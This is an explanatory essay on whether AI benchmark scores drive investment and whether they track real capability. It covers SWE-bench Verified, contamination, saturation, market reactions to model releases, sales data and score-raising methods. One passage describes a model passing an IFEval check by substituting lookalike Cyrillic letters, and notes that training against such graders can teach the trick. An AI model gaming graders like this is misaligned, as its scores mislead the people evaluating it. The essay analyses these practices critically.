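# Benchmark scores, investment and optimisation in AI: does capability rise as fast as scores?

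## What is an AI benchmark, and how can its scores feed back on themselves?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, translation, general knowledge, programming and much else, and developers usually publish a table of scores when they release a new model. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025.

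Investors and customers can read those tables too. A developer with good scores may find it easier to raise money and may spend some of it on improving its scores, in which case the benchmark influences the progress it measures.

### What SWE-bench Verified tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from GitHub, the website where programmers store and discuss code. Each problem began as an "issue", a note reporting a bug in an open-source Python project or requesting a change. A programmer later resolved the issue and added tests to check the solution.

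OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the files. A grading program then runs two groups of tests that the system has not seen. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the new code has not broken something else. An issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the system's score is the percentage of the 500 issues that it resolves. In one typical task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the answer.

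The word "Verified" refers to a clean-up of the original SWE-bench, from 2023, which contained many tasks that no system could fairly solve. In one of them, passing the hidden test required a warning message with an exact wording that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and removed the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which had solved 16% of the original tasks, solved 33.2% of the cleaned set. The model was the same, which shows that a score always depends on both the system and the test.

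A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools and number of attempts. OpenAI noted that GPT-4, an older model, scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. A leaderboard, which is a public ranking of systems by score, therefore compares combinations of model and harness, not just models. SWE-bench's leaderboard includes both simple programs that call a model in a loop and elaborate ones that write several solutions and review them.

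### Score and capability

Few people care about those 500 old bugs for their own sake. They care about capability, which here means what a system can do across the whole range of tasks that a benchmark stands for, including tasks that are not on it. If x is 1 for a task that the system solves and 0 for a task that it fails, the score on n tasks is

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

while capability is the average of x over all the tasks of that kind. Nobody can compute that second average directly. The score is an estimate of it.

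*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions that make such an estimate sound. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. There must also be enough items, drawn independently from a single population of tasks. SWE-bench Verified is reasonably large, with 500 tasks. If these were drawn independently, the standard error for a system that solves 80% of them would be about 1.8 percentage points (pp).

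SWE-bench Verified is a narrow sample of software engineering work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half its tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% from just five. Reviewers had judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Even a perfect score is therefore an estimate of skill at small, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects. Treating it as a measure of general software engineering skill requires a further argument that people or models who are good at these repairs are also good at the rest of the job.

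Independence is the weakest point. The traditional safeguard is a held-out set of test items, which the organisers keep from developers so that nobody can train on them. SWE-bench Verified hides its tests from the system during the run, but the issues, human fixes and tests have been on the public web for years, and developers train their models on the public web. When training data includes test items or their equivalents, researchers call it contamination. Brand and Denain rated the risk of contamination on this benchmark as high.

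Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best systems all score near the maximum and the differences between them are too small to tell apart from noise. Freiesleben and Zezulka put current accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998, at about 99.87%. Akhtar and colleagues compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each of 60 language benchmarks with the statistical uncertainty in their scores, and classed 29 of the benchmarks as saturated. The exact count should be treated with some caution, because when they changed how the number of test items enters the calculation, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands. The ordering from most to least saturated changed little.

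A saturated benchmark may be good news, since on a valid test it can mean that AI has solved the task, but the top systems may still differ in ability. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers took questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They showed an AI judge pairs of correct solutions to these questions and used its comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of what it would have been if they had assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. So models with perfect results on the easy questions still differed in ability, and the difference was visible in their solutions. The technique was less reliable in some earlier periods, and it underestimated the first "reasoning" models of early 2025, which work through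 a problem at length before answering.

### The loop, link by link

In this feedback loop, scores attract money, the money pays for optimisation (work to make a system perform better on tests), and optimisation raises scores. Any of these links could be missing.

For scores to attract money, investors or customers have to see them, take them as a sign of something valuable, and pay more than they would have otherwise. The last condition is hard to establish because a strong new model can produce both a high score and a rush of investment, and the score itself may have had no effect on the investment. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as central to the marketing of new models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that chief executives recite their company's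 result on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. This suggests that companies believe scores persuade people, but it is only weak evidence that investors or customers are persuaded.

The developer then has to spend the money on work that raises scores. It can also spend it on offices, lawyers or computers that serve existing customers, none of which raises benchmark scores. But Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Such spending is part of the loop only if it would not have happened without the money that earlier scores brought in.

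Finally, the work has to succeed in raising scores, which is possible only while the benchmark leaves room for improvement. OpenAI reported that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That figure does not separate work aimed at the test from general improvement in the models. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, a benchmark eventually saturates and further investment stops raising them. The cycle can then continue only if developers and their backers move to a new benchmark.

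The loop can also be weak. Suppose that one extra percentage point of score brings in m dollars, that the developer spends a share f of them on optimisation, and that each dollar of optimisation adds r points. Each pass through the loop then turns one point into m × f × r further points. If that product is 0.2, an initial gain of 1 point grows to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 points, and the loop accounts for a fifth of the total. If the product is 1 or more, the score keeps rising until something else, such as saturation, stops it. In practice m, f and r are unlikely to stay constant, but the example shows why evidence that some money responds to scores would not be enough to establish how much the loop matters.

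A loop of this kind need not be harmful, because effort that goes into a good test usually improves the thing tested. A developer who trains a model to find and fix faults in unfamiliar code without breaking anything else will get a better score on SWE-bench Verified and a better product. If the developer instead trains the model on the 500 published fixes, the score also rises, but the product may hardly change. Hellum, Jensen and colleagues (2025) make the optimistic case in *The Power of the Common Task Framework*, using an economic model in which a shared test lowers the cost of research and makes results easier to compare, so researchers put in more real effort.

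### From DARPA to the model launch

Funding and shared tests were linked well before today's AI companies existed. In the 1960s John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, helped halt most American work on machine translation and speech recognition. He chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. In a 1969 letter he complained that speech recognition was "attractive to money" for the wrong reasons, and that glamour and deceit blinded researchers as well as their funders.

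*Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, recounts how Jelinek's group compared algorithms on fixed data with automatic scoring, and how Charles Wayne adopted the idea when he started a speech-recognition programme in 1986 at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) defines this "common task" method as open competition between researchers on shared training data, with a formal, quantitative measure of success. The tests served a financial purpose from the start. DARPA first wanted them to convince sceptics that the new programme would avoid glamour and deceit, and steady gains in scores later helped to justify decades of stable funding, even though the field had no hit product yet.

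*A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (Wayne, 1991) describes a spoken-language programme in which DARPA funded ten groups, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Texas Instruments. DARPA tested speech understanding on spontaneous questions that people had put to a simulated airline information system. AT&T took part in the evaluations voluntarily, so DARPA's grants were not the only reason to compete.

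Liberman credits the method with many small improvements that gradually made speech recognition and machine translation workable in many applications. His account is admiring, and we can't compare it with how these fields would have developed without the common task. Still, it describes something very like the loop running for more than twenty years.

Academic machine learning adopted the same practice without a funder directing it. In the late 1980s David Aha, a graduate student, created a public repository of datasets. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, traces the use of datasets as benchmarks to that period. The most famous case was ImageNet, a competition to classify photographs that ran from 2010 to 2017. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2012 a neural network won by about 11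 percentage points, which turned much of the field towards the methods behind today's AI.

Benchmarks then moved into product announcements. SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of leading model launches, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which announced that the company would stop reporting it. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how benchmarks steer research, points out that venture capital and large technology companies now drive AI development, whereas government and universities mostly funded earlier breakthroughs such as the internet. DARPA organised the evaluations and paid the competitors, but a company launching a model today chooses which scores to publish, often runs the tests itself, and addresses the results to people who may never look at the test items.

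### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships that had seemed dependable tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. One example was the relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in 1997.

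The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in his 1976 paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. He argued that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, from schools in Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught children the answers to particular test questions. Campbell still thought school tests were useful indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but unreliable when the score had become the goal.

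Both laws predict distortion under pressure, but neither predicts how much. Campbell's law holds whether familiarity with the test accounts for 1 pp or 9 pp of a 10 pp rise in a developer's score. Strathern's version sounds more absolute, but read literally it fits the record badly. Companies and universities both targeted ImageNet, yet the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, which concedes most of the standard complaints about benchmarks, concludes that ImageNet reliably supported better models for nearly a decade.

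Two separate questions remain. The first is whether the loop exists, which requires that scores attract money that would not otherwise have come and that this money then raises scores. The second is whether capability rises as fast as scores. A strong loop could improve capability as much as it raises scores. Scores could also rise faster than capability without any investor involved, because the answers to a public test ended up in the training data.

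## Do benchmark scores move investment?

Economists have started to study the link between benchmarks and finance. One example is Chan's (2026) working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation*. More often, researchers assume the link. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates a market of AI providers and their customers, capital responds to scores because the designers wrote that rule in.

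A high benchmark score could bring a developer money in several ways. Investors may see the score and pay more for a stake in the developer. Customers may see it and switch to the higher-scoring model, and investors may then respond to the extra revenue without looking at a benchmark. A record score may also bring press coverage or make it easier to hire good researchers, and either could bring in money later. In each case, the score made a difference only if the developer would have received less money for an equally good model that scored lower.

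### Market reactions to new models

An event study measures how prices move around the date of some news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this for US government bonds around major releases by the developers with the highest-rated models. Bond yields, the interest rates investors earn at current prices, reflect what investors expect of the whole economy. If investors thought that AI would soon make everyone rich, or kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and long-term yields should rise.

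According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), the 2025 estimates imply that the AI releases of 2023 and 2024 left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. Yields averaged about 4.25% at the time, so this is a very large effect for a set of product announcements, and Björkegren describes it as a puzzle.

He repeated the exercise with 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025. Of these, 24 were closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, and 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 pp around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 pp around open ones. When he pooled the two kinds, the effect was small and he could not distinguish it from zero.

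Björkegren also tested whether bonds reacted differently to models with higher ratings on LMArena, a website where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Users supply the questions, so LMArena is not quite a benchmark in the usual sense. He compared releases rated above the median with those rated below it, and releases close to the best existing model with those further behind. Neither comparison showed a consistent difference in how bonds reacted.

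This is only weak evidence that bond investors don't care about ratings, even though highly rated releases should have moved yields more if they did. Each half of the sample contains at most about two dozen releases, so only a large difference would have stood out. The ratings also come from a single day in August 2025, so investors in 2023 had not seen the ratings that the analysis assigns to that year's releases. Government bonds are also only distantly connected to AI finance, so a good score could bring a developer billions of dollars without visibly affecting the price of US government debt.

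*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranks companies by their exposure to AI, meaning how closely their share prices followed weekly growth in AI use. It measures that growth from records of 380 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. In the five trading days after 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the fifth of companies with the highest exposure outperformed the fifth with the lowest by 1.7%. The gap was 0.9% after adjustment for known patterns in stock returns, and this passed only a loose test of statistical significance. Share prices reacted less to 36 releases by other developers.

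So investors do seem to treat a new model from a leading developer as news. It is less clear whether they respond to its score, because the researchers sorted releases by developer, however well the models performed. Even a disappointing model from Google counts as a frontier release. The share prices are also weak evidence about funding for AI developers, since the S&P 500 company with the highest exposure was AppLovin, which sells advertising software. The gap between the two groups of companies did not depend only on releases. It averaged 0.60% a week over the whole period, and still averaged 0.34% when the researchers excluded weeks in which one of the five leading developers released a model.

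The best-known market reaction to a model was a sharp fall in the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, on January 27, 2025. Yahoo Finance, in a headline that Björkegren cites, put the loss at a record $589 billion and linked it to questions about AI spending. Commentators attributed the fall to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier.

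DeepSeek's R1 wiped out an enormous amount of value, though at a chip supplier rather than a developer. In the simplest version of the loop, an impressive new model should be good for AI investment. Price helps to explain the difference. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, note that DeepSeek charged about a tenth of what established developers charged. Investors could reasonably wonder whether good models would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. R1's performance probably mattered in combination with its price, since a cheap but useless model would not have worried investors.

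### Why a launch cannot isolate the score

R1 is an extreme example of a general difficulty. On launch day a developer publishes its scores together with a price, a licence and a list of new features, and within hours customers can try the model for themselves. The change in a share price around the launch is then roughly

ΔP = a(S − S*) + b(Q − Q*) + cX + noise,

where S is the score, Q is how good the model proves to be in use, X is everything else in the announcement, and S* and Q* are what investors expected. The loop's first link depends on a. A release study measures only ΔP, and because better models usually get better scores, S and Q move together and nobody can tell a from b.

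The formula also shows why a market may barely move even if investors care a great deal about scores, since only the surprise counts. If everyone expects 80% and the model gets 80%, the first term is zero. Björkegren notes that a prediction market on the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5 began to move four days before the launch, and that information about how much better the model would be had been leaking for months. Borri and colleagues likewise found that the shares of highly exposed companies started to rise before the leading developers' releases.

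A cleaner test would need news about a score without news about the model, such as evaluators correcting a grading mistake months after a launch. The clean-up of SWE-bench, which roughly doubled GPT-4o's score, was such an event, but it would make a poor test because OpenAI explained exactly why the score had changed.

### What buyers and investors say

People who choose models for their work are fairly sceptical about benchmark scores. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?* (2024), including academic researchers, policy analysts, software engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A bad result could end a project, and one research engineer called it a "hammer blow". Even after a good result, people who built products usually wanted to run their own tests or watch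 users try the model before adopting it. One software developer said he had never seen anyone make a critical decision, such as whether to launch, based on a benchmark.

If buyers use scores mainly to rule models out, a small improvement is worth a lot to a developer just short of the shortlist but little to one comfortably on it, at least until rivals improve and the standard rises. Average figures for how much money an extra point brings in would hide this difference.

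The interviews as a whole are slightly more favourable to benchmarks than their best-known quotations. When the researchers sorted passages from the transcripts by topic, they marked 10 in which someone based a decision directly on a benchmark result, 14 in which a result influenced a decision, and only 2 in which it had no influence. These are counts of remarks, not people, and some come from academics, who often have to beat a benchmark to get published. Even so, the counts suggest that "not enough to decide" describes the role of benchmarks better than "no effect".

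The one venture capitalist in the group was the harshest critic. He found benchmarks a poor guide to whether a young company would succeed and complained that "public benchmarking has become like propaganda". His is the only direct testimony about investors in the interviews, and it concerns early-stage companies. Many of those build products on other companies' models, so an investor can learn about the supplier from a public benchmark but hardly anything about the start-up. Investors considering putting a billion dollars into a model developer may find benchmarks more useful.

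Analysts who write for such investors do cite scores. PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data and research on private firms, used SWE-Bench Pro to support its assessment of Anthropic's competitive position, describing it as the benchmark most correlated with real programming performance. Claude Opus 4.8 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on it by 69.2% to 58.6%. But PitchBook also wrote that "the moat is not the benchmark". It attributed Anthropic's lasting advantage to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which had annual recurring revenue of $2.5 billion and was deeply embedded in customers' systems. PitchBook based its valuation mainly on sales and used the score as supporting evidence.

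Seven of the eight participants in *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, knew that developers game benchmarks. But the paper raises the concern that people in other fields may choose a model by its rank without the expertise to judge the benchmark.

### What customers buy

Sales data allow a more precise test than interviews. Zhang and colleagues collected weekly figures from OpenRouter, where software developers can buy access to models from nearly every major company. They matched each model to its results from Artificial Analysis, which runs models through a common set of benchmarks, and combined those results into a single index. They call this index "capability", although it consists entirely of benchmark scores.

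Their main equation is

ln(sᵢ/s₀) = θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢ + other terms,

where sᵢ is the model's share of the tokens sold, s₀ is the share of free, unmatched and very small models, kᵢ is the benchmark index and pᵢ is the price. The other terms account for things such as speed, the identity of the developer and the week. With 11,004 weekly observations on 261 models, from February 2024 to May 2026, they estimated θ at 2.74, with a standard error of 0.37. Since e to the power of 2.74 is about 15, a model that stands one standard deviation higher on the index sells about fifteen times as much as an otherwise similar model at the same price. Halving the price, by their estimate of λ, multiplies sales by only about 1.6. The price figure is the shakier of the two, because expensive models may have advantages that the data do not capture.

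How much the index mattered depended on what customers used the models for. Zhang and colleagues estimated the relationship separately for twelve uses, and six are shown below. The second column of figures gives the multiplier for one standard deviation on the index, calculated from their estimates up to May 2025. The third shows how quickly a leading model loses half its share as newer ones arrive.

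| Use | Share of classified tokens | Effect on sales of one standard deviation | Weeks until a leading model's share halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | × 21 | 9 |
| Technology | 21.7% | × 8 | 14 |
| Science | 10.3% | × 6 | 15 |
| Role-play | 9.7% | × 9 | 29 |
| Translation | 0.9% | × 6 | no decline |
| Trivia | 0.1% | × 1.7 | 37 |

Including data up to October 2026 makes the multipliers smaller, and the one for programming drops to about 7. This is partly because the later tables list only the fifty largest models for each use. Programming still has the largest multiplier, which makes sense because a mistake in a program can waste hours, unlike one in a trivia game.

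If customers follow the index, the equation implies that a model that stays the same should lose customers at a rate of θ(1 − s)g as its rivals improve, where s is the model's share and g is the growth in rivals' scores. For programming, the predicted loss was about 6% a week and the measured loss was about 8%. Across all twelve uses, the measured rates were on average 0.96 times the predicted ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.10. Translation was the clear exception, with a predicted loss of 3% a week and no loss in the data.

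These results show that benchmark scores predict sales very well, at least among customers of this kind, but not that customers read the scores. A buyer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one string in a program, and so can easily try two and keep the better one. If models that score well also work well, the index will predict sales even if every buyer ignores it.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether brand or the choice of benchmarks explained the result. When they controlled for changes in each developer's fortunes from quarter to quarter, θ changed by 5%. When they used an index that the research group Epoch AI had built from different benchmarks, the estimate was within 11% of the original. Neither check separates the effect of a score from the effect of the quality it measures, because a model's index never changes after release and every estimate therefore compares different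 models. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured qualities such as reliability could account for some of the effect.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles about 2% of the tokens used worldwide, and large companies with negotiated contracts do not use it. These companies have to check and integrate a new model before switching, so they probably respond more slowly to a change at the top of a leaderboard.

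This helps reconcile the sales data with the interviews. A company that tests models on its own tasks may well choose the one that also leads the public benchmarks. Its managers could truthfully say that the public score did not determine their choice, yet the purchase would still strengthen the correlation between scores and sales.

### From customers to investors

If benchmark scores influence sales at all, investors may respond to the sales. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave investors information about its business in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reads the filing as showing that more than 80% of current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That fits the rapid turnover on OpenRouter, where a leading model loses half its share of revenue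 within twelve weeks. But some of the shift to new models happens without customers choosing it, because developers often make a new model the default in their own products.

Quality can be measured without a benchmark score. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers spent 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. An investor can connect that figure to demand more directly than a percentage of test problems solved, but its meaning depends on which tasks Anthropic counted and whether the results were equally good.

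Revenue can also suffer when customers think a developer has fallen behind. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes the slowdown to a period of weaker "relative practical model quality", when users disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Prediction market estimates of the company's value fell by about 4% on the revenue news. The explanation is one commentator's opinion, and he also mentions problems over data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Still, it is a plausible example of how model quality can affect investors through customers, even if neither group looks at benchmark scores.

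### Press coverage and hiring

Press coverage may have contributed to the Nvidia sell-off. R1 had been available for a week before the shares fell, so the market was not reacting to the initial release of the model or its results. Investors may have needed a week of coverage and discussion to decide that a cheap Chinese model mattered to an American chip company, but they may equally have spent that week studying DeepSeek's costs. To separate these explanations, one would have to compare models that had similar scores and prices but received different amounts of attention.

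Scores could also affect investment more slowly, through hiring. One of the research team leaders whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed said that an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, so a researcher's career can depend on scores long before any investor becomes involved. Another interviewee said that a public dataset attracts technical people to the problem it represents. A developer with record results might find it easier to recruit such people, and investors might then pay for the team, though that last step is a guess. Salary, computing power and colleagues could all matter more to a good researcher than the leaderboard position of the company's latest model.

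### Money also raises scores

Suppose that a study found that the developers with the best scores had also raised the most money. This would prove very little, because money buys computing power and computing power raises scores. Zhang and colleagues build that direction of causation into their economic model, in which a developer's position relative to the best available model changes according to

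dk/dt = F(c) − (δ + g)k.

Here k is the developer's relative capability, c is the computing power it buys, and F is a function that rises with c. The last term is the relative capability it loses through wear on its own systems, δ, and progress at the frontier, g. A developer that stops buying computing power falls behind. If AI development worked this way, rich developers would have high scores even if investors never saw them.

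The order of events does not show whether scores attract investment. A company with famous founders might raise $5 billion in January, spend it on training, publish a record score in September and raise another $10 billion in December. The score may have attracted the second round, but the founders' reputation may also explain both rounds, and the first round paid for the training that produced the score. Investors also finance models that do not exist yet, so some money arrives because they expect a high score, months before anyone can measure it.

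Near-ties between developers offer a way around this problem. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, a lead of 1 percentage point is well within the range of chance. If two models are practically equal and luck decides which comes first, any later difference in sales or funding between narrow winners and narrow losers should be due to the ranking, not to money or quality. A study would need many such contests and would have to exclude those in which a developer kept changing its harness until it won.

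Even if higher benchmark scores clearly brought in more funding, that funding would not necessarily lead to better models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion of it, although it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. For a developer with that much cash, another billion dollars from investors impressed by a benchmark result might make no difference to the next model.

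## How do developers turn money into higher scores?

Developers can spend money to raise a benchmark score in many ways. They can train a larger model, which usually does better at a wide range of tasks, including those on the benchmark. They can also test 27 versions of a model and publish only the best result, which can raise the published score even if all 27 are equally good. Most methods fall between these extremes, and developers combine them, so outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed.

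### More computation in training

Developers train a language model by making it predict the next token in a huge amount of text and adjusting it slightly after each guess. With more computing power, they can train a bigger model on more text. Such a model tends to get better at translation, programming and law at once, because the training did not target any of them. Of all the ways to raise a score, this is the most likely to raise capability too, and the most expensive. Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to computing, far more than any published estimate of what a developer spends on data or evaluation.

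Even general training can produce gains specific to one test if the training data contains that test's questions and answers, a problem called contamination. AI Engineer's *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), the write-up of a talk by Nick Heiner, points out that developers have to work actively to keep this material out. Heiner was presenting the views of Surge AI, which sells training data and makes benchmarks.

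Computing power also cannot teach a model what its training text leaves out. The web contains many finished spreadsheets but few records of how an accountant decided which of two conflicting invoices to trust. Developers buy records like these from specialist suppliers.

### Expert data and practice tasks

Suppliers sell worked examples by doctors, bankers and engineers, and reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading. The model attempts each task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned good grades more likely. To build an environment like SWE-bench, a supplier can take a software project that isn't in the benchmark, restore the code to its state before a bug fix, and use the project's own tests as the grader.

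Reliable prices are hard to find. AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026) reports a talk in which Sean Cai, who writes about the market for training data, said that each leading developer buys from 20 to 30 suppliers because developers doubt that any one supplier can produce more without losing quality. He put spending at "maybe" $10 billion to $15 billion a year per developer, but did not explain what the figure covers. Heiner's estimate is easier to check. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year and needs 60 hours to create a good programming task, each task costs about $15,000 and a set of 1,000 costs $15 million. He was pricing a benchmark, but practice tasks of the same quality should cost about the same, so a developer that has raised billions can afford a great many.

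Whether this practice transfers beyond the test depends on how closely the tasks imitate it. A model that practises on a thousand bugs from unfamiliar projects should get better at fixing bugs in general, but one that practises mostly on Django, the project behind nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, may mainly get better at fixing Django bugs. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) report that researchers suspect some developers of choosing training examples so similar to SWE-bench tasks that the effect resembles memorisation.

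Cai distinguishes records of real work, such as the history of changes to a program, from exercises that experts invent for a supplier. He considers invented exercises useful for teaching the basics but a poor substitute for real work later. He also alleges that suppliers routinely sell invented exercises as records of real work, so a developer may buy test-like data without meaning to.

A model can also learn to pass automatic grading without doing the task. Heiner gave an example from IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. One task asks for a story that uses the capital letter I at most once, but the grading program only counts the letter and doesn't check that the answer is a story. A response that replaced each I with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter got full marks. A model trained against a grader like this could learn the trick, which would raise its score without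 improving its writing.

### More computation and more attempts during the test

Developers can also spend money after training, by letting the model reason for longer or try each task several times. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. But something then has to pick out the successful attempt. This can be easy in programming, where the harness can run tests on each solution, but much harder for a legal memo. Extra attempts don't help with tasks the model never solves.

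The improvement is real, but customers get it only if they pay for the same computation. OpenAI's run on ARC-AGI, which reportedly cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, showed what its model could do at that price but was a poor guide to what an ordinary subscriber would get. A score reported without its cost can therefore overstate the capability of the product on sale, even if the developer did nothing that improves performance only on the test.

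### A favourable harness

A better harness can raise a score a great deal without any change to the model. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) gives the example of SWE-agent, a harness that raised GPT-4 Turbo's performance by 10.7 percentage points. If a developer sells its harness with the model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, customers also benefit from these improvements. They benefit much less if the harness is tailored to the quirks of one benchmark.

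Heiner described a task from AutomationBench, a test of office work with software tools, that shows how small those peculiarities can be. The grading program accepted a phone number in only one format, which the instructions did not specify. By Heiner's account, Anthropic's Fable did the task correctly 80% of the time but scored 20%, the same as the company's much smaller Haiku model. A developer who noticed this could add a sentence about phone numbers to its harness and might gain 60 points on the task. The higher score would be more accurate. Tuning a harness can correct a benchmark's mistakes as well as exploit them, and readers can't tell from the final score which happened.

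Marie compared four models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released within a week in September 2026. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, Meta reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic 67.4% for Fable 5.1. These scores are not directly comparable, because each developer tested its own model under its own conditions and disclosed only some of them. For competing models, the developers often copied scores from public leaderboards or each other's announcements.

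Copying a published score is reasonable if the conditions match. Often they did not, as the figures for two older models show:

| Benchmark | Model | Score in Anthropic's announcement | Score in Meta's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |

Meta gave Anthropic's model nearly twice the score on AutomationBench that Anthropic did, so it was not simply making its rivals look bad. Marie attributes such gaps to differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. Both announcements put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparisons within one table may still be useful. Comparing a score from Meta's table with one from Anthropic's could produce an error of more than 20 points.

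### Choosing which results to publish

A developer that has run a large set of tests can publish only the flattering results at almost no extra cost. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 different benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one model. A few, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were widely used.

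So a reader comparing two new models will often find that their developers chose different tests. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers now highlight benchmarks mainly to tell a story of progress that suits their position in the market. Their figures are consistent with that, but the variety also has innocent reasons. A developer of image models needs different tests from a developer of programming tools, and developers had little time to adopt a benchmark released in November. The best evidence of selective reporting would be the scores that developers measured and left out, which outsiders cannot see.

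A developer can also choose which version of a model to test. According to Branford and Kraft, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A customer who read the whole table would have assumed that a single model had achieved all the best scores, but no such model existed.

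### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The most detailed evidence about selection comes from LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and now goes by the name Arena. Its users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Arena cannot simply rank models by the share of these "battles" they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that assigns each AI model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

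P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

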